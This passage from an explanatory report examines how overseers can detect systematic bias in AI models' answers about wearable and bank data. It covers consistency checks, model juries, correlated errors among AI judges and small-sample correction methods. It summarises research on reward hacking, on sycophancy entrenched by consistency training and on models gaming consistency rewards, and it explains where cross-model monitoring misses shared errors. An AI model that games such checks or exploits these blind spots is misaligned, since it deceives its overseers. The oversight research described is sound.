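while the answer for the fortnight is T₁ + T₂ + b. The gap between them is b, so the check reveals both the size and the direction of the bias without any ground truth. With k parts instead of two, the gap is (k − 1)b.

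If instead every answer is 0.87 times the truth, the weekly answers add up to 0.87T₁ + 0.87T₂, which equals the fortnight's answer of 0.87(T₁ + T₂). The table shows both cases for a user who ran 30 km in the first week and 40 km in the second.

| | Truth | Always 5 too high | Always 0.87 of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 30 | 35 | 26.1 |
| Second week | 40 | 45 | 34.8 |
| Sum of the two | 70 | 80 | 60.9 |
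| Fortnight, asked directly | 70 | 75 | 60.9 |
| Gap | 0 | 5 | 0 |

An assistant could produce the third column by including an extra day in every period, if the user ran 5 km on each extra day. PHIA's answer key had this kind of fault, since its "last 7 days" covered eight. The fourth column could come from a watch that assumes too short a stride. Changing the units doesn't expose that error, because a distance multiplied by 0.87 still converts correctly from kilometres to miles. If both faults are present, the gap still equals b, so it gives no information about the 0.87.

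Random error adds noise to the gap, but averaging repeated answers reduces it. If each answer has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 km, the gap, which combines three answers, has a standard deviation of 2 × √3, or about 3.5 km. A single gap of 5 km would be weak evidence of a systematic error. Asking all three questions ten times and averaging reduces the standard deviation to about 1.1 km, which makes an average gap of 5 km hard to explain by chance.

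Adding up the parts exposes a constant error only if it enters once per answer, not once per reading. The WHOOP band that overestimated deep sleep by 31 minutes a night would add 217 minutes to a week and 434 to a fortnight, so the weekly totals would still sum to the fortnight's. Averages hide even a constant that enters once per answer. If two weekly averages are both b too high, their mean and the fortnight's average are also b too high, so they still match. Nobody adds up VO2 max readings, so a watch that reads 6 units low and one that reads 13% low both pass. Only an outside measurement, such as the treadmill test, exposes either error.

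Bank records can partly substitute for an outside measurement because the bank reports the balances separately. Suppose an account rises from $1,000 to $1,400 in a month, with $4,000 coming in and $3,600 going out. If an assistant reported both flows at 0.87 times their actual values, its figures would imply a rise of $348, which is $52 too low. The check catches this proportional error because the change in the balance doesn't pass through the assistant's calculation.

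Reconciliation also catches the double-counted credit card if both accounts are linked. If the user makes $3,000 of purchases and a $3,000 payment, their combined balance falls by only $3,000, so a spending total of $6,000 can't be right. Reconciliation doesn't catch errors in what the payments were for. If the assistant treats rent as a transfer to a friend, the totals still balance. Similarly, if a sleep tracker labels half an hour of lying awake as sleep, time asleep and time awake can still add up to the right time in bed.

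Adding more checks can't close this gap. Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* that for some kinds of consistency, a test can cover everything the rules imply about a set of answers, so no further test of those answers could find a violation. The answers can still be bad, because the rules don't determine which beliefs a model should hold. For example, a forecaster who was certain that every share would rise by exactly 150% tomorrow would be consistent.

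Wrong answers often survive these changes. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, mostly from professional exams, with ten kinds of change, such as reordering the options, rewording the question or adding irrelevant text. Of 2,014 wrong results, 60% remained highly consistent across the variants, and in 78% of those the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. Keeping only the consistent results would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, a worthwhile improvement, but most of the errors would still have passed the check.

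### Training a model to pass

A program can score most of these checks without labels, so developers can also use them as a training reward. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Position*. They think many faults persist because developers grade each answer separately, which can't reveal conflicts between answers. They also want training to include ground truth, to prevent trivial solutions. For example, an assistant that reported zero for every distance would pass the splitting and unit tests.

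Training on the splitting test alone could make answers worse. Suppose an assistant reports 0.87 times the true distance plus 5 km. For the user who ran 30 and 40 km, it gives 31.1 and 39.8 km for the weeks and 65.9 km for the fortnight. The weekly answers add up to 70.9 km, so the check fails by 5 km. If training removes the constant but leaves the 0.87, the answers become 26.1, 34.8 and 60.9 km. The weekly answers now add up to the fortnight's, but all three are further from the truth.

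Paleka and colleagues observed a milder version of this. They built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted the probabilities to make them consistent. It became more consistent on the checks they had targeted, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. They warn that a model trained on a consistency score could learn to raise the score without improving its forecasts.

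Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers carries a similar risk. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) shows mathematically that, without enough encouragement to vary its answers, a model trained this way settles on whichever answer was most common at the start, right or wrong. Encouraging all answers equally can keep the right one available but can't make it more common than a wrong majority answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that collapsed when trained this way on mathematics, apparently because it had learned to insert the same wrong answer each time. Its scores on programming and general knowledge hardly changed, so tests in those subjects wouldn't have revealed the problem.

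In the broadest experiment, reported in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave open-weight models a known fault, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The training reduced *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task) in 63% of runs. It reduced *sycophancy*, in this case confirming a user's wrong answer to a sum, in only 25% of runs, and mostly made it worse. Africa and Mani suggest that the training weakened reward hacking because it varied from one answer to the next, and strengthened sycophancy because it was already stable. A systematic error in reading personal data is also stable, so it is more like the sycophancy.

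The result may not carry over directly to consumer assistants. The faults were artificial, and sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in base models but hardly changed in models already trained to follow instructions. Earlier researchers had used one of the same methods on ordinary models and found that it reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models answered before this training. The method trains a model to give the same answer with a misleading hint as without one, which helps if the answer without the hint is right but spreads the error if it is wrong.

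Some evidence also suggests that consistency and accuracy can improve together. Andrews cites a study by Aguiar and Kashaev in which training a forecasting model on artificial data that obeyed the rules of consistent choice made it much better at predicting what consumers bought. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) tested the reverse by training a model with 8 billion parameters on how real events turned out. The model's consistency violations fell by 15% overall under the betting measure but rose by 46% on the check of opposites.

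Training on outcomes is safer than training for consistency because the reward depends on the truth, and any gain in consistency is a by-product. For fitness estimates, this would mean training on treadmill results. A developer who had only watch readings would be training the assistant to match those readings, including any errors in them.

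## What does agreement between answers or models prove?

A user who doubts an assistant's answer can ask again or try another assistant, as Fowler did with ChatGPT and Claude. Overseers do this on a larger scale when they have models vote on an answer or grade each other's work. But two matching answers may contain the same error.

### Asking one model again

*Self-consistency* is agreement among one model's repeated answers to the same question. Developers choose the most common answer and estimate confidence from the share of answers that match it.

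Both uses assume that wrong answers tend to differ from each other. Suppose that each time a model answers a question, it has a 40% chance of being right and a 10% chance of giving each of six wrong answers. The right answer will almost certainly win a vote among 100 answers. But if all the wrong answers are the same, voting is less accurate than a single answer. The right answer then wins a vote among 15 answers only 21% of the time, and a vote among 101 answers about 2% of the time.

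Many errors in personal records are of this second kind, such as adding the phone's steps to the watch's.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that a model repeats in 15 random samples, even if the wording varies. They tested nine open-weight models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more.

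Semantic entropy, a standard error detector, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures their spread. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, its AUROC was 0.88 for inconsistent errors but 0.46 for self-consistent ones, slightly worse than chance. This result is almost guaranteed by the definition, because answers that all mean the same thing have no spread, and correct answers cannot have less. The results for a probe trained on the model's internal activations are more informative. Its AUROC fell from 0.92 for inconsistent errors to 0.79 for self-consistent ones, and adding a probe on a second model that read the same answers raised the second figure to 0.87. A second model can therefore help detect self-consistent errors, at least on general-knowledge questions.

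On hard questions, a model can be wrong about half the time even when its answers mostly agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed data from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who had models answer each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, in 77% of cases at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers but was slightly more accurate.

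The 48% isn't an estimate for current assistants, since GPT-4.1 dates from 2025. The figure is also uncertain because the participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model version, and some questions may have faulty answer keys. Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions, and GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than the smaller model did, but was no more accurate. Some of the agreement was on the option's letter rather than its content. When Ding reordered the options, GPT-4.1 mini kept choosing the same content on only 35% of questions. Still, higher agreement went with higher accuracy in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59.

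Independent runs can agree on a mistake because the model may tend to give the same wrong answer to a question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this with Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They simulated answers to each question by drawing them independently, according to how often the model had given each answer in other runs. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement behind wrong majorities on the science questions, and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. For five open-weight models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement.

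### Reasoning makes errors rarer but more alike

Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models with themselves, with reasoning switched on and off. The *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, stayed fixed, so differences in training can't explain the results. Each model answered every problem eight times. If n of the answers to a problem are wrong, and n_a of those give the particular answer a, the *collision index* is

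C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

which is the chance that two wrong answers picked at random are the same. Suppose a model gives six wrong answers to a problem: 12 four times, 15 once and 20 once. The index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4.

The index was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks), by a median of 0.13. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The increase remained when the comparison included only problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning, in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems. This restriction matters because reasoning changes which problems a model gets wrong, and that alone could have raised the index.

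Reasoning also made errors rarer. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out for voting, which captured about a quarter of the possible improvement on MATH-500 with or without reasoning. With reasoning, an overseer who uses disagreement to find errors has fewer to find, but disagreement is a slightly weaker signal. For the smaller model on MATH-500, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.95 without reasoning and 0.92 with it. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark that Althoubi tried was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

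### When two models accept the same false claim

If a second model checks the first, the overseer will miss any false claim that both accept. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) show in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that the rate of this *false agreement* depends only on each model's error rate and the correlation between their errors.

Take a set of false claims, such as "your fitness has improved" about users whose fitness hasn't. Let E₁ be 1 if the first model accepts a claim and 0 if it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second model. Their averages, p₁ and p₂, are the models' error rates on these claims. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models accept, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations.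 A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. If their errors were independent, both models would accept 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%, of false claims. The correlation adds 0.3 × √(0.09 × 0.0475), or about 2 percentage points, so about 2.5% of false claims pass both models. The better model accepts 5% on its own, so the weaker model misses about half of the better model's errors.

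| Error correlation | False claims that pass both | Share of the better model's errors that the other misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 75% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 100% |

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of 15 open-weight models on five sets of claims and found average correlations of 0.25 for the models' written verdicts and 0.28 for one type of probe on their activations. With probes, the second model exposed only about two-fifths of the better model's errors.

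Two assistants that read the same personal record also share any errors in that record. These tests didn't include this source of correlation. For users who changed watches, the correlation between the two models' errors could be near its maximum, however different the models are.

### A lower bound without labels

The formula for false agreement requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure part of false agreement without that knowledge, by extending the consistency checks of Fluri and colleagues to two models. They pair each claim with its complement, so exactly one of the two is true. For example, an overseer could ask separately about "your average resting heart rate was higher in May than in April" and "your average resting heart rate was not higher in May than in April". If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false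 claim, whichever one it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on false agreement.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. The overseer can count these six without labels, which gives a bound of 6%, compared with the actual rate of 10%. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. When both models do this, their answers are consistent, so without labels the overseer can't distinguish them from agreement on the truth.

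Further analysis of the same verdicts cannot reveal a shared reversal. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" on such a pair would make the models right without changing the answers the overseer sees.

After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the bound captured 30% to 78% of the false agreement in their written verdicts, depending on the dataset. For probes, which Gorbett and colleagues trained on both claims of each pair, it captured 5% to 77%. A low bound is therefore not evidence that two models share few errors, since they may just be good at avoiding contradictions.

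Checking whether an assistant's answers contradict each other is especially likely to miss confident systematic errors. Suppose a new watch changes a user's readings and the assistant mistakes the change for better fitness. It will accept "your fitness has improved" and reject "your fitness has not improved". It will contradict itself only if its interpretation of the data changes between the two questions.

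An overseer with access to the models' activations can at least use them to decide which agreed claims to check first. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the agreed claims by how close the less certain of the two probes was to changing its verdict. Of the 10% of claims closest to a change, 23% were false agreements, compared with 10% of all agreed claims. Checking in this order finds more false agreements per check, but it will tend to miss false claims that both models accept with confidence.

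### Choosing a different kind of model

A common precaution is to use a checker from another model family, such as Llama to check Qwen. In the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, this lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe. But false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The benefit is small because about half of false agreement came from the product of the error rates in the formula, which a lower correlation doesn't change. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an overseer will learn much more from measuring a particular pair than from knowing who made the models.

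Models from different families often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In a small test by Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice the rate expected from each model's preferences for particular answer letters.

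In the finance test by Zhang and colleagues at Vanguard, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 items. If their errors were independent, both would have been consistently wrong on only about 45. The excess doesn't prove that the models learned the same misconceptions, since some questions are harder for every model. But an overseer who relies on agreement will miss these errors whatever their cause.

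Tan and colleagues report a much lower figure, but it is not directly comparable. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. That figure includes questions the larger model got right, while the 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong. Free-form questions also allow many more wrong answers than four-option ones. The two results suggest that a stronger second model catches many errors because it is more accurate, but that when it is also wrong, it may well give the same wrong answer.

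Shared errors also distort grading. Suppose an assistant gets 70 of 100 questions right, and the model grading it would get those 70 and 10 others right. Both are wrong on the remaining 20. If they give the same wrong answer to 12 of those, the grader marks all 12 as right, and the assistant's score rises from 70 to 82. In tests of real models, Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

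### How many votes a panel is worth

Adding more models helps less than the number of votes suggests. If k judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

Independent judges would achieve the same variance with fewer votes. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is therefore

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

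*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer key for each of the 1,000 items was the majority opinion of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6 votes.

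The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. A panel of judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of these, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini.

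Ambiguous sentences may explain part of this, since the majority opinion is a questionable ground truth for them. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. By a rough estimate, panels of ten people were worth four to six votes.

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a whole panel fails. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of record, and each of three models is wrong about two kinds.

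| | Model A wrong on | Model B wrong on | Model C wrong on | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 25% of records |
| Second panel | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | never |

In both panels, every pair of models is wrong together on 25% of records, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that, in practice, all the models tested on MATH-500 failed together on 5.2% of problems, about 2.5 times the share predicted from their pairwise correlations.

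### Where juries work

The best evidence for agreement comes from mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers solve each problem once, without seeing each other's work, and took the most common answer. Liu compared this jury with self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from one model's repeated attempts. Both methods chose among the same 12 solutions to each problem, all written by one of the four models. On 30 problems from AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, self-consistency chose a right solution for 11 problems. The jury did so for 17, which were all the problems with at least one right solution among the 12. In a separate comparison, four different models also beat repeated answers from one model of similar accuracy, so stronger members don't explain the whole gain.

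On MATH-500, the four jurors agreed unanimously on 85% of problems and were right on 99.5% of those. Unanimity was much less reliable on GPQA Diamond, where it was right 76.9% of the time, and on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with up to ten options, where it was right 70.2% of the time. (The science result may be partly due to the setup. The jury's overall accuracy on GPQA Diamond was about 36%, whereas Ding found that one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right on 63% of a 48-question sample.)

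Liu's jury and Kohli's panel differ less than their results suggest. The average error correlation between Liu's models was 0.47, higher than the 0.39 in Kohli's panel. But a vote fails only if enough models give the same wrong answer. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, while Kohli's task allowed only two. Kohli also compared the panel with its best member, a harder standard than self-consistency. Liu acknowledges that a jury may not beat its best member when the members differ greatly in strength.

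In Liu's model, the chance that a jury of M AI models agrees on one wrong answer is the chance that all M are wrong, multiplied by s^M, where s is the chance that a wrong model gives the most attractive wrong answer. Suppose four models are all wrong together on 10% of questions. If s is 0.5, they agree on the same wrong answer on 0.10 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.6%, of questions. If the questions are yes-or-no, each has only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and the models agree on a wrong answer on the full 10% of questions.

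Even when a question about personal data has thousands of possible numerical answers, models can agree on the same wrong one, as they can on a yes-or-no question. For example, every model that counts both card purchases and payments of the card bill as spending will report the same doubled total. Liu found similar shared errors on the science questions, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit. A jury is therefore good at catching slips in calculation but poor at catching a wrong rule that all its members follow.

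### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Some statistical methods use agreement to estimate each judge's accuracy when the right answers are unknown. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the best-known one in 1979. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and uses them to estimate each judge's error rates. It then weights the votes by those rates to get better provisional answers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

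Three models and a yes-or-no question are enough to show why this can work. Let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be the models' accuracies, and assume that their errors are independent. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate of the first two is

a₁₂ = c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)

which can be rearranged as

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2c₁ − 1)(2c₂ − 1)

The three pairs give three such equations with three unknowns. Multiplying the equations for the two pairs that include the first model, and dividing by the third, gives

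(2c₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

If the first model agrees with each of the others 74% of the time, and the other two agree with each other 68% of the time, the right side is 0.48 × 0.48/0.36 = 0.64. The first model's accuracy is then 90%, and the other two come out at 80%. (Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 20% fit the same agreement rates, so the method also has to assume that the models are mostly right.)

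Now suppose a fifth of users have changed watches, and all three models make the same mistake about those users. For everyone else, the models are as accurate and independent as before.

| | Independent errors | Same error for a fifth of users |
|---|---|---|
| First model agrees with each of the others | 74% | 79% |
| Other two agree with each other | 68% | 74% |
| Estimated accuracies | 90%, 80%, 80% | 92%, 85%, 85% |
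| True accuracies | 90%, 80%, 80% | 72%, 64%, 64% |

The models have become much less accurate, but the estimates have gone up because the method treats shared errors as right answers.

The method has performed poorly with real models. In Kohli's main test, it was right on 70.7% of items, while a simple majority vote was right on 72.0%. On the most favourable of four datasets, it closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Gorbett and colleagues found that, on film reviews, it underestimated false agreement for most pairs of models. Later methods allow for some dependence or add logical constraints, but they also need an assumption about how errors occur together, and an overseer can't check that assumption without the right answers.

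### Error common to every model

A general proof of this limit comes from Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Write the score that judge j gives an answer as

r_j = q + e_j

where q is the true quality and e_j is the judge's error. Now add any amount h to the true quality and subtract it from every judge's error. The scores don't change, because (q + h) + (e_j − h) is still q + e_j. Since h can differ from one answer to the next, no analysis of the scores alone can separate the true quality from an error that all the judges share.

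The same argument applies to measurements. If three assistants estimate a user's VO2 max at 34, 35 and 36, the true value may be 35, with no common error, or 41, with a common error of −6. The gaps between the estimates are the same in both cases.

Disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between judges. If each error is the sum of a common part c and an independent individual part u, then for J judges

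mean squared error of the average = variance of c + (variance of u)/J

expected disagreement = (variance of u) × (J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from their own mean. The table compares two panels of nine judges.

| Standard deviation of common error | Standard deviation of individual errors | Disagreement | Mean squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
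| 5 | 2 | 3.6 | 25.4 |
| 0 | 5 | 22.2 | 2.8 |

An overseer who preferred the panel with less disagreement would choose the one with nine times the squared error.

The risk grows when a developer generates many answers and keeps the one a panel scores highest. That answer may have scored well because it is good or because the judges share an error. Afrin and Shihab show that the expected overstatement can grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates.

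To identify an error the judges share, an overseer needs an additional assumption or a measurement from outside the panel. The lower bound from complementary claims assumes that exactly one claim in each pair is true, and it finds only the shared errors that violate this assumption. An outside measurement can find the others, but its own random errors look like shared errors because the overseer subtracts the same faulty number from every judge's score. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two measurements whose errors are independent. For VO2 max, a treadmill test could provide one of them, but another model reading the same watch data couldn't provide the other.

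## How can overseers estimate bias from a few known answers?

Giving every user a treadmill test would reveal the bias in an assistant's fitness advice, but it would be too expensive. An overseer can estimate the bias with known answers for only some of the users, and some kinds of known answer cost almost nothing.

### Where known answers come from

Invented records are usually the easiest source of known answers. To measure the effect of one fault, an overseer can give the assistant each invented person's records twice, once clean and once with the fault. Suppose the assistant's weekly step totals for 100 people average 50,000 with clean data and 62,000 after the overseer adds data from a phone that counted some of the same steps. The fault adds 12,000 steps on average, and any error that affects both versions equally cancels out.

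The number of people matters more than the number of questions. In the *AskWearables* test, each fault appeared in only one person's data. One person's data can show that a fault can mislead a model, but not how often it does. To estimate a failure rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, an overseer needs about 250 people (1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8/0.05² ≈ 246). Asking more questions about the same person adds little if the assistant repeats its errors.

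The answer key needs checking too, as PHIA's eight-day weeks showed. For the data questions in *WearableQA*, Lee and colleagues had their program evaluate all ten options and kept only questions with exactly one correct option.

An overseer can also create a known answer by destroying the pattern in a real record. Putting a user's days in random order removes any lasting trend, so an assistant that still reports one is probably treating noise as a trend. To test claims that two measures are related, the overseer should shuffle only one of them, because shuffling whole days would keep each night's sleep paired with the same day's steps and preserve any real link between them.

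Even a careful assistant will sometimes report a trend in shuffled data, because some trends appear by chance. The software that Kodathala and colleagues built reports a trend only when the slope is at least 2.5 times its standard error. About 2% of shuffled four-week records would meet that threshold, so an assistant that finds trends in 40% of them is reporting far too many.

Shuffling makes the test a little too easy, though. Real days resemble their neighbours, and two unrelated measures that both drift slowly can look correlated for weeks. Mismatching users, as Lee and colleagues did to check their patterns, avoids this. If the sleep data comes from one person and the exercise data from another, each series keeps its own drift but neither can affect the other. (Weekends and seasons can still move both.)

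An overseer can also use mismatched users to estimate how many of an assistant's claims are false. If the assistant reports a link between sleep and exercise for 60% of real users and 45% of mismatched ones, as many as three-quarters of the links it reports for real users may be noise.

None of these methods can detect an error in the watch itself. To detect that kind of error, the overseer would probably have to pay for reference measurements, such as treadmill tests, on a random sample of users.

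Some answers can be checked later without extra work. If an assistant forecasts each user's month-end balance on the 10th, the bank supplies the correct figure three weeks later. A cholesterol forecast can be checked against the user's next blood test. The overseer should record whether each forecast was too high or too low.

But a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. A user who expects to run out of money may stop spending, which makes an accurate forecast look too pessimistic. The overseer can avoid this by having the assistant make forecasts for a random group of users and hide the forecasts from them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering a similar method for medical devices, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In "shadow deployment", a device runs alongside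 normal care without affecting it. Hiding the forecasts doesn't solve the other problem with later outcomes, which is that people with a worrying blood test are more likely to be tested again.

People who change watches provide a natural experiment for comparing the two devices. A user who wears both for two weeks measures the difference between them directly. Few people do this, but an overseer with data from many switchers can compare their last two weeks on the old watch with their first two on the new one. Any one person's fitness may change in that month, but the average fitness of 400 people is unlikely to jump on the day they change watches. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 3 units of VO2 max, the average change across 400 people has a standard error of 0.15 units.

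Some people buy a watch because they are about to start training, so their fitness may really improve. People who replace a watch with the same model are a useful comparison because they may also start training, but their readings come from the same kind of device as before. If an assistant reports better fitness for 40% of people who switched models and 12% of people who kept the same model, the extra 28 percentage points probably come from the switch. Kodathala and colleagues avoid this error in their product by calculating a personal baseline from one source at a time and restarting it when the user changes device.

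The comparison gives only the difference between two watches. If both read 6 units too low, switchers will show no jump at all.

### Correcting 10,000 answers with 200 tests

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, combines many unchecked answers with a small checked sample. It takes the average of the unchecked answers and adjusts it by the average error in the checked sample.

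Suppose an assistant tells 30% of 10,000 users that their fitness is poor. The overseer picks 200 users at random and gives each a laboratory test.

| | Truly poor | Not poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant said poor | 28 | 34 | 62 |
| Assistant didn't | 8 | 130 | 138 |
| Total | 36 | 164 | 200 |

In this sample, the assistant flagged 31% of people as poor, but only 18% were. It wrongly flagged 17% and missed 4%, so it overstated the poverty rate by 13 points. Subtracting those 13 points from the 30% flagged among all users gives a corrected rate of 17%.

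To find the margin of error, give each checked person a correction of −1 for a false flag, +1 for a miss and 0 for a right answer. These corrections average −0.13, and their variance is 0.17 + 0.04 − 0.13² = 0.193. The variance of the corrected rate is then

0.193/200 + (0.30 × 0.70)/10,000 = 0.00099

The square root is 3.1 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 6 points and the true rate is probably between 11% and 23%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the first term, so adding more unchecked users would hardly reduce it. Halving the margin would take about 800 laboratory tests.

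Overseers can estimate the bias directly from the same sample. The assistant overstates poor fitness by 13 points, give or take 6, which is too much to attribute to chance.

However, the 200 laboratory tests on their own would have given a rate of 18% with a smaller margin, 5.3 points. This assistant's flags are so unreliable that correcting them in full adds more noise than the 10,000 answers remove. A later version of the method fixes this by giving the unchecked answers a weight w:

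corrected rate = 18% + w × (30% − 31%)

Setting w = 1 gives the original method, and setting w = 0 ignores the unchecked answers. The best weight depends on how closely the flags follow the truth, and here it is about 0.39.

| Method | Estimated rate of poor fitness | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's 10,000 answers, unchecked | 30% | 0.9 |
| 200 laboratory tests alone | 18% | 5.3 |
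| Prediction-powered, full weight | 17% | 6.2 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 17.6% | 4.7 |

The first row has the smallest margin and the worst estimate. The last row is as precise as about 256 laboratory tests alone, so the 10,000 answers added as much precision as about 56 more tests would have. Answers from a more accurate assistant would add more.

An overseer could reduce the margin slightly, to about 4.3 points, by testing 100 flagged and 100 unflagged users and weighting the two results by 30% and 70%.

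The method's gain in precision depends on how much the errors vary, not on how large they are. If an assistant estimated everyone's VO2 max exactly 6 units too low, a handful of treadmill tests would be enough to correct the average for all 10,000 users.

The correction applies to the group and can't correct any individual user's answer. Of the 62 people flagged in the sample, 34 weren't truly poor. At that rate, about 1,650 of the 3,000 flagged users received a false warning, and the overseer doesn't know which ones. But the developer would learn that a flag is right only about 45% of the time, and could have the assistant tell users so or stop giving the warning.

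The calculation also assumes that the 200 people are a random sample. If the overseer relies on volunteers, too many of them may be fit people who are willing to run on a treadmill. In the Series 10 study, the watch's readings were furthest below the truth among fitter people, so such a sample could contain too many false flags and make the corrected rate too low. The least fit users may also be the hardest to test, since some people with heart disease shouldn't exercise to exhaustion. Inviting users at random doesn't solve this if most decline.

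### When the sample contains no errors

Suppose an overseer checks 200 answers for dangerous advice and finds none. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. After 200 clean answers, the overseer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.5%, which could still mean dangerous advice for up to 150 of 10,000 users.

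The rule holds only if the answers are independent. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses to textbook emergencies. The rule would put its failure rate below 2.3% if those responses were independent, but they covered only four conditions. If the result depends mostly on the condition, the test had about four independent cases, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 53%.

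A random sample can also miss errors in rare groups. Suppose 1% of users have a device whose data the assistant misreads, and half of them get wrong answers as a result. A sample of 200 will contain about two people from this group, and has a 13% chance of containing none. The fault adds only half a point to the overall error rate, which is too little to notice when the margin of error is 6 points.

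Testing 60 people from that group alone would measure its 50% error rate to within about 13 points, precise enough to reveal the problem. The margin depends mainly on the number of people tested, so a group that makes up 1% of the population needs nearly as many tests as one that makes up 50%. The total number of tests therefore rises with each group the overseer wants to check.

### Comparing users with the population

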